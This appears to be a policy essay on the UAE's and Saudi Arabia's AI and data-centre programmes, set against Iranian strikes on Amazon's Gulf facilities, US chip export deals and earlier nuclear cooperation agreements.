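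Qatar got a written American security promise despite having little computing capacity. In October 2025, three weeks after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha, Trump signed an order under which the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own security. Zalayat counts only five data centres in Qatar, but the country hosts the largest American air base in the region.

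### The strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. ABC News' *Ball in America's court, Araghchi says amid stalled peace talks* (2026) reports that the first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders. Iran retaliated against Gulf states with American bases, and on 1 March its drones reached data centres of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

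Amazon confirmed that drones "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Another drone landed close enough to an Amazon site in Bahrain to damage it. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf had trouble for more than 24 hours. This was the first known time that military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre, according to Reuters reporting in The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

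Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once, which ordinary recovery plans had not allowed for. Customers who kept backups in another region could restore their systems there. Gulf rules that keep sensitive records inside the country make such backups harder, so governments that seek control over data through sovereign AI can leave it more exposed in a war.

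The outages continued long after the first day's disruption to banks and taxis. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, and the loss of a second zone in April took it completely offline. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that on 30 April both regions still couldn't support customers' applications and Amazon had stopped charging for them. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) covered the claim, which CNBC could not verify.

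On 15 September Amazon admitted that some data was permanently lost. According to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026), the loss covers all data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. Amazon was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

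### What Iran said about its targets

Iranian officials didn't present the damage to the data centres as accidental. In March the Tasnim news agency, which is close to the Revolutionary Guard, published a list of sites belonging to American companies that had links to Israel and whose technology armies had used. Belshaw's *US Big Tech infrastructure as "legitimate targets"*, a blog post that relays Al Jazeera's account, names Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle among the companies.

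The Guard itself then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets. The Next Web (2026) describes all 18 as American, but w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that the list included the Emirati company G42. On 3 April, Guard general Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video of the Stargate UAE site, the first specific installation the Guard had threatened to destroy.

Iran threatened to attack Stargate UAE if Trump carried out his own threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. Iran was therefore using Abu Dhabi's most prestigious project as leverage to restrain the United States.

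Iran had a simple reason to spare Stargate UAE in April. The first batch of advanced Nvidia chips reached the UAE only in May, so an attack would have destroyed a building site and left Iran without the threat of attacking it. Tom's Hardware asked why Iran hadn't already hit the site if it could, and wondered whether the Amazon strikes had been lucky shots. Luck is an unlikely explanation for two direct hits on separate Amazon sites.

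### The war in December

The fighting has eased, but the war isn't over. Washington and Tehran announced an agreement in mid-June to end it and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to Arab News' *Deal is reached to end Iran war* (2026). They were exchanging strikes again within two weeks. The Star's *Talks continue as the US seeks Iranian pledge* (2026) reported that the ceasefire had ended by 11 July, though talks continued. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) described a further pause in August that also failed to produce a lasting settlement.

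On 4 December, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. Any data centre that opens in Abu Dhabi this winter will be about 200 kilometres from Iran, which has threatened to destroy it.

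### Did American computing deter attack or draw it?

The kind of shield Zalayat describes works by making an attacker fear that the United States will join a fight it would otherwise avoid. In 2026 the United States had started the fight, so Iran had little more to fear from hitting an American data centre. The strikes show that hosting American computing gave no protection in this war, but they can't show whether it would have changed the US response to an attack like the one in 2019.

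Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) distinguishes two dangers for a state with a stronger ally. The ally may abandon it in a crisis or drag it into a war it didn't choose. Gulf rulers who hosted data centres may have done so to avoid being abandoned, but they increased the risk of being dragged into a war.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts much of the blame on Washington. It accuses Washington of treating investment in data centres as a test of loyalty and then using the centres for military purposes. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, which argues for fewer American military commitments abroad. Iranian officials gave the same reason for choosing these targets, but they would have done so whether or not the American military used the sites.

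Iran would very probably have attacked the UAE and Bahrain even without American computing there, because both host American bases. The computing seems to have affected which buildings Iran hit more than which countries it attacked, though that is still serious for the buildings' owners.

Washington wants G42 to become an American company by April 2027 to keep its chip approval, but the change could put G42 at greater risk of Iranian attack. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI's $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* quotes Iran's threat against technology companies in the region "that have American shareholders". Becoming American would strengthen that stated reason for attacking G42. Refusing would do little to protect the company, because it already has American shareholders and was already on Iran's list.

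The war also casts doubt on the idea that Gulf oil no longer matters to Washington. By early December American forces had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through the strait, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude, CBS News reported. That is roughly a hundred days of the strait's normal oil traffic. Washington had helped to start the war that closed the strait, so the escorts partly address a disruption it helped to cause. Still, the navy was escorting tankers nine months into the war, while Amazon had told its customers to move their work out of the region, which is possible for most computing but not for oil that has to leave through the Gulf.

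### Building under fire

The UAE has changed its construction plans more than its ambitions. Besides splitting up the 5-gigawatt campus, officials are considering underground halls, drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling, according to 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report. In the same article, Daniel Benaim, who handled Arabian Peninsula affairs in the Biden administration, compares the war to an earthquake for economies that had promoted themselves as safe havens.

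Spreading data centers across several sites gives only limited protection. Amazon had already separated its zones, but simultaneous strikes overcame that safeguard. Smaller sites are also better suited to answering users' questions than to training large models, which requires closely linked chips. An Iranian drone of the common Shahed type costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, while Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE puts one 100-megawatt building with its chips at about $3.8 billion. Interceptors are therefore worth buying even at several million dollars each.

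Nobody has published what insurers now charge for a Gulf data centre. Ordinary property policies exclude war damage, so an owner needs separate cover or has to bear the risk. By the earlier estimates, cheap Saudi electricity saves a one-gigawatt site about $125 million a year. Even an annual war premium of 0.3 per cent on $45 billion of buildings and chips would cancel that saving.

Investors are still signing deals, but Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* reports that they are examining force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from its obligations after an event outside its control. These clauses determine whether a tenant must keep paying for a data hall that a drone has wrecked. At Oracle's rates, a 100-megawatt building with chips earns about $1.3 billion a year, so a nine-month outage would put about $1 billion in rent at stake, and a bank that lends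 against that rent will want to know who would bear the loss.

In July, the fifth month of the war, MGX closed its first fund above target, but it can invest that money anywhere. Humain's October agreements with Nebius and an American customer are better evidence of continued interest in the Gulf, because the computers will be in Saudi Arabia. In September, AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) reported that Silicon Valley companies were still exploring ways to move some of their computing abroad and that both monarchies were competing for it. A shortage of sites and power in the United States has apparently kept some American companies interested in places they might otherwise have ruled out.

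### Military AI

The UAE is the more advanced of the two in military AI. Its main arms maker is EDGE, a state-owned group that Abu Dhabi formed in 2019 from about 25 companies. EDGE makes guided bombs, armed drones and unmanned boats. In 2022 it presented the Hunter 2-S, a set of small drones that share information and coordinate their attack. In November 2025 it formed a joint venture with the American company Anduril to build autonomous aircraft, and the UAE committed to buy the first 50.

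Civilian and military research are closely linked in Abu Dhabi. Faisal Al Bannai, EDGE's first chief executive and later its chairman, also became secretary general of the council that oversees TII, the maker of the Falcon models. Space42, a listed company in which G42 is a major shareholder, operates communications satellites and radar satellites that can take images through cloud, and it uses AI to analyse the radar images. Farmers, port operators and intelligence officers can all use such images.

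The Saudi counterpart to EDGE is Saudi Arabian Military Industries (SAMI), which the PIF founded in 2017. Its electronics division makes radios, sensors and command systems. SAMI's main purpose has been to move defence production into Saudi Arabia. The kingdom wants to spend half of its military equipment budget locally by 2030 and had reached about 25 per cent by the end of 2024. Mohammed bin Salman still imports most advanced weapons, so military AI will reach his forces mostly as part of imported systems.

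Military needs can't explain gigawatt data centres in either country. The software that guides a drone has to run on a small processor inside it. Analysing satellite images and intercepted messages takes more computing, but that work would suit the proposed mountain sites better than it would suit a campus that American companies can monitor.

A wish for secure supply may explain more. Zalayat points to Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to cut off some services to the Israeli military after pressure over the war in Gaza. A Gulf commander who relied on a foreign company's model could likewise lose access to it in the middle of a campaign. Falcon, K2 and ALLaM give the Emirati and Saudi governments a fallback that no supplier can switch off.

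### Chips as a reward for an ally

When BIS gave the UAE better export status in July 2026, it partly justified the decision by citing the war. The agency wrote in the Federal Register that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the campaign against Iran, but did not say what the role was.

As well as covering computing, the rule lifted special restrictions on exports, and on help from Americans, for Emirati missiles and drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. BIS said the wider changes would better equip the Emirati armed forces to support American interests. The armed forces' licence-free access to AI chips doesn't automatically extend to EDGE, a state-owned company.

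Zalayat expected data centres to bring the Gulf states military support. In July, at least officially, the UAE's own military support helped it obtain its chips. The war was probably more the occasion for the approval than its cause, since the two governments had agreed on the AI framework nine months before the war began, and BIS also cited trade, investment and Emirati export controls. But an American official who wants to withdraw the approval now has to explain why Washington is punishing a wartime ally.

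### How the two states differ

| Possible security motive | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Give Washington a reason to defend the country | Plausible, with OpenAI as main tenant and eight American companies free to bring chips | Weaker, with fewer American tenants so far and much more oil to offer |
| Build military AI | Real, through EDGE, but it needs little computing | Real, through SAMI, with heavy reliance on imports |
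| Keep services if a foreign supplier withdraws | Falcon and K2, and perhaps military data centres in mountains | ALLaM, and Chinese models as a reserve |
| Match a rival's AI | No clear sign | No clear sign beyond commercial rivalry with the UAE |

The last row matters most for the comparison with nuclear weapons. A security-driven entrant starts an AI programme because it fears a rival's military or technological power. Both monarchies fear Iran, but the threat comes from drones, missiles and mines, which a better language model wouldn't stop. Any security that Gulf rulers get from data centres would come from the United States.

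The Gulf monarchies have less reason to count on American protection now. The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) reported in June that Washington's Gulf allies had lost faith in the American guarantee. If Abu Dhabi had built its data centres mainly to obtain protection, the strikes on Amazon should have made it reconsider the project. Instead, it kept its American partners, planned to continue with Stargate UAE and looked into buying interceptors, as one would expect of a ruler who wanted the data centres for income and standing and regarded any protection as a bonus.

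Protection is still probably a larger part of that bonus for Abu Dhabi than for Riyadh. The UAE faces Iran across a narrow sea and has too few citizens to raise a large army. American companies with billions of dollars of equipment in the UAE would at least have a reason to lobby for the country in Washington.

Saudi Arabia has sought protection more directly, signing a mutual defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025 and a defence agreement with the United States two months later. It is also involved in a ground war in Yemen, where data centres offer it no protection. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported on 3 December that a Houthi strike had killed four senior Syrian soldiers who were working with Saudi-backed forces there. Humain is building its first 100 megawatts at Oxagon, which is closer to Yemen than the Israeli port of Eilat, where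 the Houthis have repeatedly aimed their fire.

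## Whether these states are easier to bargain with than states that fear a rival

Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE to restrain American bombing, and some strategists expect governments to make similar threats to restrain AI development. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the leading AI powers already live under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". On their account, if one state comes close to building an AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything, its rivals will wreck the project, because they could end up at the mercy of that state or of an AI that nobody controls. They would begin with spying and hidden sabotage of training runs. If that failed, they would use cyberweapons against cooling systems and power plants, and perhaps missiles against data centres.

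Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use such threats to obtain inspections, but they expect little from agreements alone, writing that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." Their strategy deals mainly with superpowers, which can deter one another, and with terrorists and small pariah states, which they think should get no chips. The Gulf monarchies fit neither group. They are rich customers, and threats are unnecessary if they will give up a dangerous project in exchange for something they want more.

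A deal would also reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify large data centres, since a bunker could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Emirati officials, however, are considering underground halls because of Iranian drones. A foreign power with inspectors inside could distinguish protection against drones from preparation for such a bid, but one that relied on satellites and threats might not.

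### A simple model of the ruler's choice

Suppose that a ruler can either host American-controlled computing or build an independent AI programme. He accepts hosting if

H + S > pV − C.

H is the value to him of hosted computing, after allowing for the conditions attached to it. S is the value of any side payments, such as arms or a defence agreement. V is the value of a successful independent programme, p is its chance of success, and C is its cost.

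The table applies this to two invented rulers who have the same chance of success and the same costs, and differ only in their motives. One wants income and prestige, while the other fears a rival and needs AI that no supplier can switch off in a crisis. The units could be billions of dollars.

| | Wants income and prestige | Fears a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted computing (H) | 10 | 2 |
| Successful independent programme (V) | 14 | 60 |
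| Chance of success (p) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cost (C) | 6 | 6 |
| Expected value of going alone (pV − C) | −1.8 | 12 |
| Side payment needed | None | More than 10 |

A ruler who fears a rival gets little from hosted computing because the supplier could withdraw it when he needed it most. He would also worry about secrecy. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that American courts can order American cloud companies to hand over records wherever the servers are, and a government's questions to an AI reveal what the government is planning for.

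The income-seeking ruler accepts without any side payment. He would rather do nothing than run a programme that loses 1.8, so Washington could impose conditions that cost him up to 10 before he walked away. This is the simplest form of the claim from the study of proliferation.

Small changes to the numbers weaken the claim. If Washington withholds chips and the chance of success falls to 0.1, the fearful ruler's own programme has a net value of zero (0.1 × 60 − 6 = 0), and he too accepts hosting without a side payment. In this example he accepts whenever his chance of success is below about 13 per cent. A ruler can therefore look easy to satisfy only because he has no good alternative.

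Domestic motives can also lead a ruler to demand a larger side payment. If the first ruler came to see his own frontier model as essential to his family's standing, and valued it at 60, he would demand a side payment of more than 2. Distrust also increases the side payment a ruler demands. If the fearful ruler saw only an even chance that Washington would deliver a side payment, he would want one worth more than 20.

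Hosting may itself change the ruler's chance of success, because it puts the chips on his territory. By the earlier estimate, a full gigawatt site could train a model the size of Grok 4 in 18 days. If hosting raised the chance from 0.1 to 0.3, a fearful ruler who had accepted for free would want more than 10, while an income-seeking ruler would still be content with hosting. The ruler's motive therefore matters more once the chips have arrived.

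In practice, Abu Dhabi both rents computing to OpenAI and funds its own models, K2 and Falcon. It can afford to fund them because models well behind the frontier are cheap to build.

### Scoring the two states

A state is easier to bargain with if it concedes more and sooner, lets foreigners own and inspect its projects, and keeps its word. The most important sign of this would be a promise not to train frontier models independently.

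| Measure | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions made | High: G42 dropped Huawei, and American companies are to help run the campus | Medium: Humain accepted security and reporting conditions, but Huawei still supplies the phone networks |
| Speed | High: G42 promised to drop its Chinese suppliers within two weeks of press reports | Mixed: Humain won a licence within six months, but years of pressure over Huawei produced no break |
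| Foreign ownership and inspection | High: American shareholders, audits and a monitoring system on trial | Low on ownership; the inspection terms are secret |
| Compliance afterwards | Fair, with doubts about where G42's Chinese shares went | Too early to score |
| Giving up independent frontier training | No public promise | No public promise |

The UAE does better than Saudi Arabia on most measures. It may go further on ownership if G42 becomes an American company to keep its chip approval. It also has better export controls, which make its promises easier to enforce. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country to work with local authorities, according to the Federal Register. Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations", according to a US government assessment quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear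 Cooperation* (2026). That assessment concerned nuclear technology, but a country without such rules would also find it harder to stop re-exports of AI chips.

Neither state has made the concession that would matter most to Hendrycks and colleagues, and as far as the public record shows, Washington has never asked for it. American officials have bargained over suppliers, customers and owners, which are secondary to a ruler who wants rent and standing. The absence of a frontier model is not a concession either, since Abu Dhabi has put so little computing into its own models that it may not want one yet.

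Washington could test how much each ruler values independence by proposing that neither state train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without American consent. Abu Dhabi's largest known training runs are about a twentieth of that size, so a ruler interested mainly in income would lose almost nothing by signing. A refusal, or a demand for very large concessions in return, would suggest that the ruler values the option of independence much more than his spending implies.

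### The two nuclear agreements

Washington has asked both states for a similar promise before, about nuclear fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors run on. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Either technology can also produce material for a bomb, so American negotiators try to persuade countries that buy reactors to do without them.

The UAE's government had already said that it would buy nuclear fuel abroad, and Article 7 of its agreement with the United States, the *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), made that policy a legal obligation. No American partner had accepted such an obligation in an agreement of this type before. If the UAE breaks it, the United States can stop cooperating, demand its equipment and material back, and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Before it could receive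 American nuclear exports, the UAE also had to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider powers to look for hidden nuclear work.

In return, the United States promised to try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel, and to give terms at least as favourable as those it gave any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. Abu Dhabi gave up little by renouncing enrichment, because it wanted electricity and had no enrichment plant to close.

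Saudi Arabia at first seemed willing to do the same. The Arms Control Association reported in 2009 that the kingdom had agreed the year before, in a preliminary arrangement, not to pursue sensitive nuclear technologies. Its position then hardened, and more than a decade of talks stalled because it would neither renounce enrichment and reprocessing nor adopt the Additional Protocol. In 2023 the energy minister said the kingdom wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle".

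Washington eventually dropped both conditions. U.S. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and his Saudi counterpart signed an agreement in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes it as the basis of a partnership worth billions of dollars.

| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Possible after a two-year joint study and written consent; up to 5%, or 20% after another study |
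| Additional Protocol | Required before American exports | Not required |
| Inspections | Wider IAEA access, including undeclared sites | Extra IAEA access, usually at 24 hours' notice, but only at sites used for cooperation with the United States |
| Commercial terms | Fuel supply from international markets | A preference for approved suppliers, mostly American |

The 20 per cent limit matters because enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. But the agreement doesn't oblige Washington to supply the technology, and Wright has said there is no near-term reason to bring enrichment to a country without a reactor. If the joint study concludes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi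 Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. Outsiders can't confirm this because two side letters remain confidential.

The Saudi agreement was not yet in force in early December. The administration sent it to Congress in late August for a review of 90 days of continuous session. Congress could stop it only by passing a resolution and overriding Trump's veto. On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reported that the agreement should take effect later that month, but that the Democratic Congress that sits from January could hinder its implementation. White House officials insist that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the agreement's text contains no such condition.

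Saudi Arabia got better terms by holding out, but this delayed its nuclear programme. The UAE now runs the Barakah plant, while the kingdom has yet to build its first power reactor. Their AI programmes have followed a similar course so far, with the UAE, the more accommodating of the two, getting better access to chips.

### Does fear of Iran explain the difference?

Saudi leaders have said that an Iranian bomb would change their plans. Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in 2018 that "if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, we will follow suit as soon as possible." His foreign minister said in 2022 that "all bets are off" if Iran got an operational weapon. A ruler who expects to need a bomb has good reason to keep the option of enriching uranium and to limit inspections.

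The UAE also fears Iran. It lies closer to Iran than Saudi Arabia does, and since 1971 Iran has held three islands that the UAE claims. Iran had been enriching uranium for about three years when Abu Dhabi renounced enrichment in 2009, and it was already enriching when Riyadh made its own preliminary promise. Because both countries faced this threat, it can't by itself explain why only Saudi Arabia refused to renounce enrichment.

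Prestige may also play a part. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent, and a Saudi crown prince who sees his country as the leading Arab power might resent accepting less than Iran got. Prestige is a weaker explanation for his refusal of the Additional Protocol, since 144 states have ratified one and few people would think less of him for joining them. It seems more likely that he wants to keep his options open, though some governments dislike intrusive inspections on sovereignty grounds alone.

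Saudi Arabia also had more alternatives. Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies have competed to build its first reactors. FDD (2026) reported that the Trump administration had hinted Riyadh might turn to suppliers such as China for sensitive technology if Washington refused. The hint may have exaggerated the danger. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, observes that neither China nor Russia has shown much interest in giving its customers enrichment technology. Another alternative is Pakistan, whose defence minister said that his country's nuclear programme "will be made available" to Saudi Arabia if needed, according to PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*.

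The best evidence that motive matters comes from comparing Saudi Arabia's negotiations with Washington over nuclear fuel and over AI chips. The kingdom has a stated security motive on nuclear fuel, and it held out for more than a decade until Washington gave way. It accepted conditions on its first large chip purchase within six months of founding Humain, and a security motive for its AI project is hard to find. The ruling family and the alliance were the same in both cases. But Riyadh could choose among several reactor builders and had no comparable choice of chip suppliers, and Washington never asked it to give up an AI technology permanently. The comparison therefore supports the claim that motive matters, but it does not separate the effect of motive from the effects of these other differences.

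### Dependence as the rival explanation

A state may accept American terms because it depends too heavily on American support to risk losing it, whatever it wants the technology for. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested this idea on nuclear weapons. He used a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

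Miller argued that the threat of sanctions has deterred leaders who depended on American trade or protection from starting weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat credible. The leaders who went ahead had little to lose, so Washington ended up imposing sanctions on the leaders who were hardest to sway. Those sanctions rarely stopped a programme that was already under way, but counting only these cases misses the programmes that the threat prevented.

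Miller's statistics fit this argument. His thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), found that states dependent on the United States had been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the sanctions policies began. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since (Brown University, *Nicholas Miller*). Other changes could account for part of the decline. Supplier countries tightened their export controls in the same period, and most of the world joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

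South Korea and Taiwan fit the claim about motives least well. Both had begun work on nuclear weapons while facing enemies that wanted to take them over, yet both gave in to American pressure to stop.

| Case | Feared rival | What it needed from Washington | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1970s | North Korea | Troops and loans | Cancelled a French reprocessing plant in 1976 |
| Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s | China | Arms and nuclear fuel | Shut its research reactor in 1988 |
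| Pakistan, 1970s to 1990s | India | Aid and arms, which Washington resumed in the 1980s | Built a bomb |
| UAE, nuclear | Iran | Protection and nuclear technology | Renounced enrichment |
| Saudi Arabia, nuclear | Iran | Protection, but it had other reactor suppliers | Kept the option; no enrichment plant so far |
| UAE, AI | No clear AI rival | Chips and protection | Met nearly all public demands |
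| Saudi Arabia, AI | No clear AI rival | Chips and protection | Met some demands |

Fear alone would have led Seoul and Taipei to refuse. Of the 26 American nuclear cooperation agreements that Menton counts in force, only those with Taiwan and the UAE meet the so-called gold standard, under which a state gives up both enrichment and reprocessing. The two have little in common except heavy reliance on American protection.

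Saudi Arabia fits Miller's argument better than its refusal suggests. Miller was explaining whether states start weapons programmes, and there is no evidence that the kingdom has started one. Dependence may have kept it from building a bomb without persuading it to formally give up the option. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are in much the same position on frontier AI, since neither has seriously tried to build it or promised not to.

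The Gulf monarchies seem to have been fairly easy to bargain with over AI, but the case that their motives are the reason is only moderate. Dependence on American chips would probably have led a government more afraid of a rival to make most of the same concessions. Motive better explains why Washington had to give so little in return. South Korea gave up its reprocessing plant while American troops were stationed in the country to protect it, whereas Abu Dhabi removed Huawei's equipment for the chance to buy chips.

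Miller's results also suggest that Washington should act early. Its threats worked best on states that had not yet begun a weapons programme. In the thesis, he found that threats could also stop an existing programme, but only where the state depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. If the same holds for AI, an agreement on frontier training would be much easier to reach now than after MBZUAI or TII had started a large training run.

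Hosting large data centres could strengthen that position. Research summarised by Harvard's Belfer Center shows that civilian nuclear programmes increase a state's technical ability to build a bomb but also expose it to sanctions that could cripple its power supply. Similarly, a Gulf data centre campus full of American chips would make its owner better able to train a frontier model, but the owner would also have much more to lose by trying.

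### Whether success raises the price

A ruler who depends on visible achievements might never be satisfied. Once his subjects have seen him win 35,000 chips, another 35,000 won't impress them, so he needs a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, then five, then the same legal status as America's closest allies. A ruler who fears a rival might be easier to bargain with in this one respect, because a guarantee he believed in would remove the reason for his programme.

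Nuclear diplomacy shows how states can come to demand more. The UAE's agreement allows it to seek a revision now that Saudi Arabia has obtained looser terms, and CFR's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks whether the Emiratis will do so. In November 2025, half a century after South Korea cancelled its reprocessing plant, Washington dropped its objection to Korean enrichment and began to negotiate over the details, the Arms Control Association reports. Bell and Tretter (2023) expected the United States to have more trouble making and upholding nonproliferation deals, and to have to "pay more" for the ones it made.

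In the bargaining over AI, the escalating demands have come mostly from Washington, most recently over G42's nationality. The Emirati rulers' need for success may have weakened their bargaining position. Their president unveiled a 5-gigawatt campus beside Donald Trump, and American officials know he can't easily abandon it unfinished.

The Gulf states could demand more if they bought chips jointly, much as they have coordinated oil production through OPEC, the exporters' cartel. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that they compete instead. Each can therefore expect another to take a deal it refuses.

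Abu Dhabi has also looked for alternatives in Europe. MGX has invested in Mistral, the leading French maker of language models, and the UAE has committed tens of billions of dollars to data centres in France. These deals give it another source of models and another place to invest, but they do little to help it bargain for chips, where its position is weakest, because Mistral doesn't make them.

The Gulf monarchies' motives can also change. Iran attacked many of its neighbours in 2026, and as a result many of them will probably decide they would benefit from a nuclear deterrent, according to the Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation*. Their AI programmes haven't changed in a similar way. But a government that came to doubt American protection would have more reason to want military AI that Washington couldn't switch off, and Abu Dhabi's plans for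 data centres inside mountains may be an early sign of that.

### AI programmes that fear does drive

China is the obvious comparison because its government treats American control of advanced chips as a danger to national security. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying some Nvidia chips, accepting slower progress in return for a larger market for Huawei. Abu Dhabi made the opposite choice, which is consistent with caring more about building quickly than about independence.

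France is a milder case. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that its military has an agreement with Mistral that requires all AI operations to run on infrastructure France controls. A government planning for war evidently wasn't willing to rent that capability from a foreign cloud company. Yet France welcomes Emirati money for its commercial data centres, so a state can insist on independence for its army and still bargain freely over the rest.

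China and France are very thin evidence. China has its own chipmakers and a huge home market, which would give it a much better alternative than any Gulf state has, even if it feared nobody. France is an American ally with its own successful model-maker, and neither country has faced an offer like the one Washington made to G42. A fair test would need a country about as rich and as short of chips as the UAE that wanted AI because it feared a neighbour's AI. It would also need a public record of what Washington asked of that country and what the country refused.
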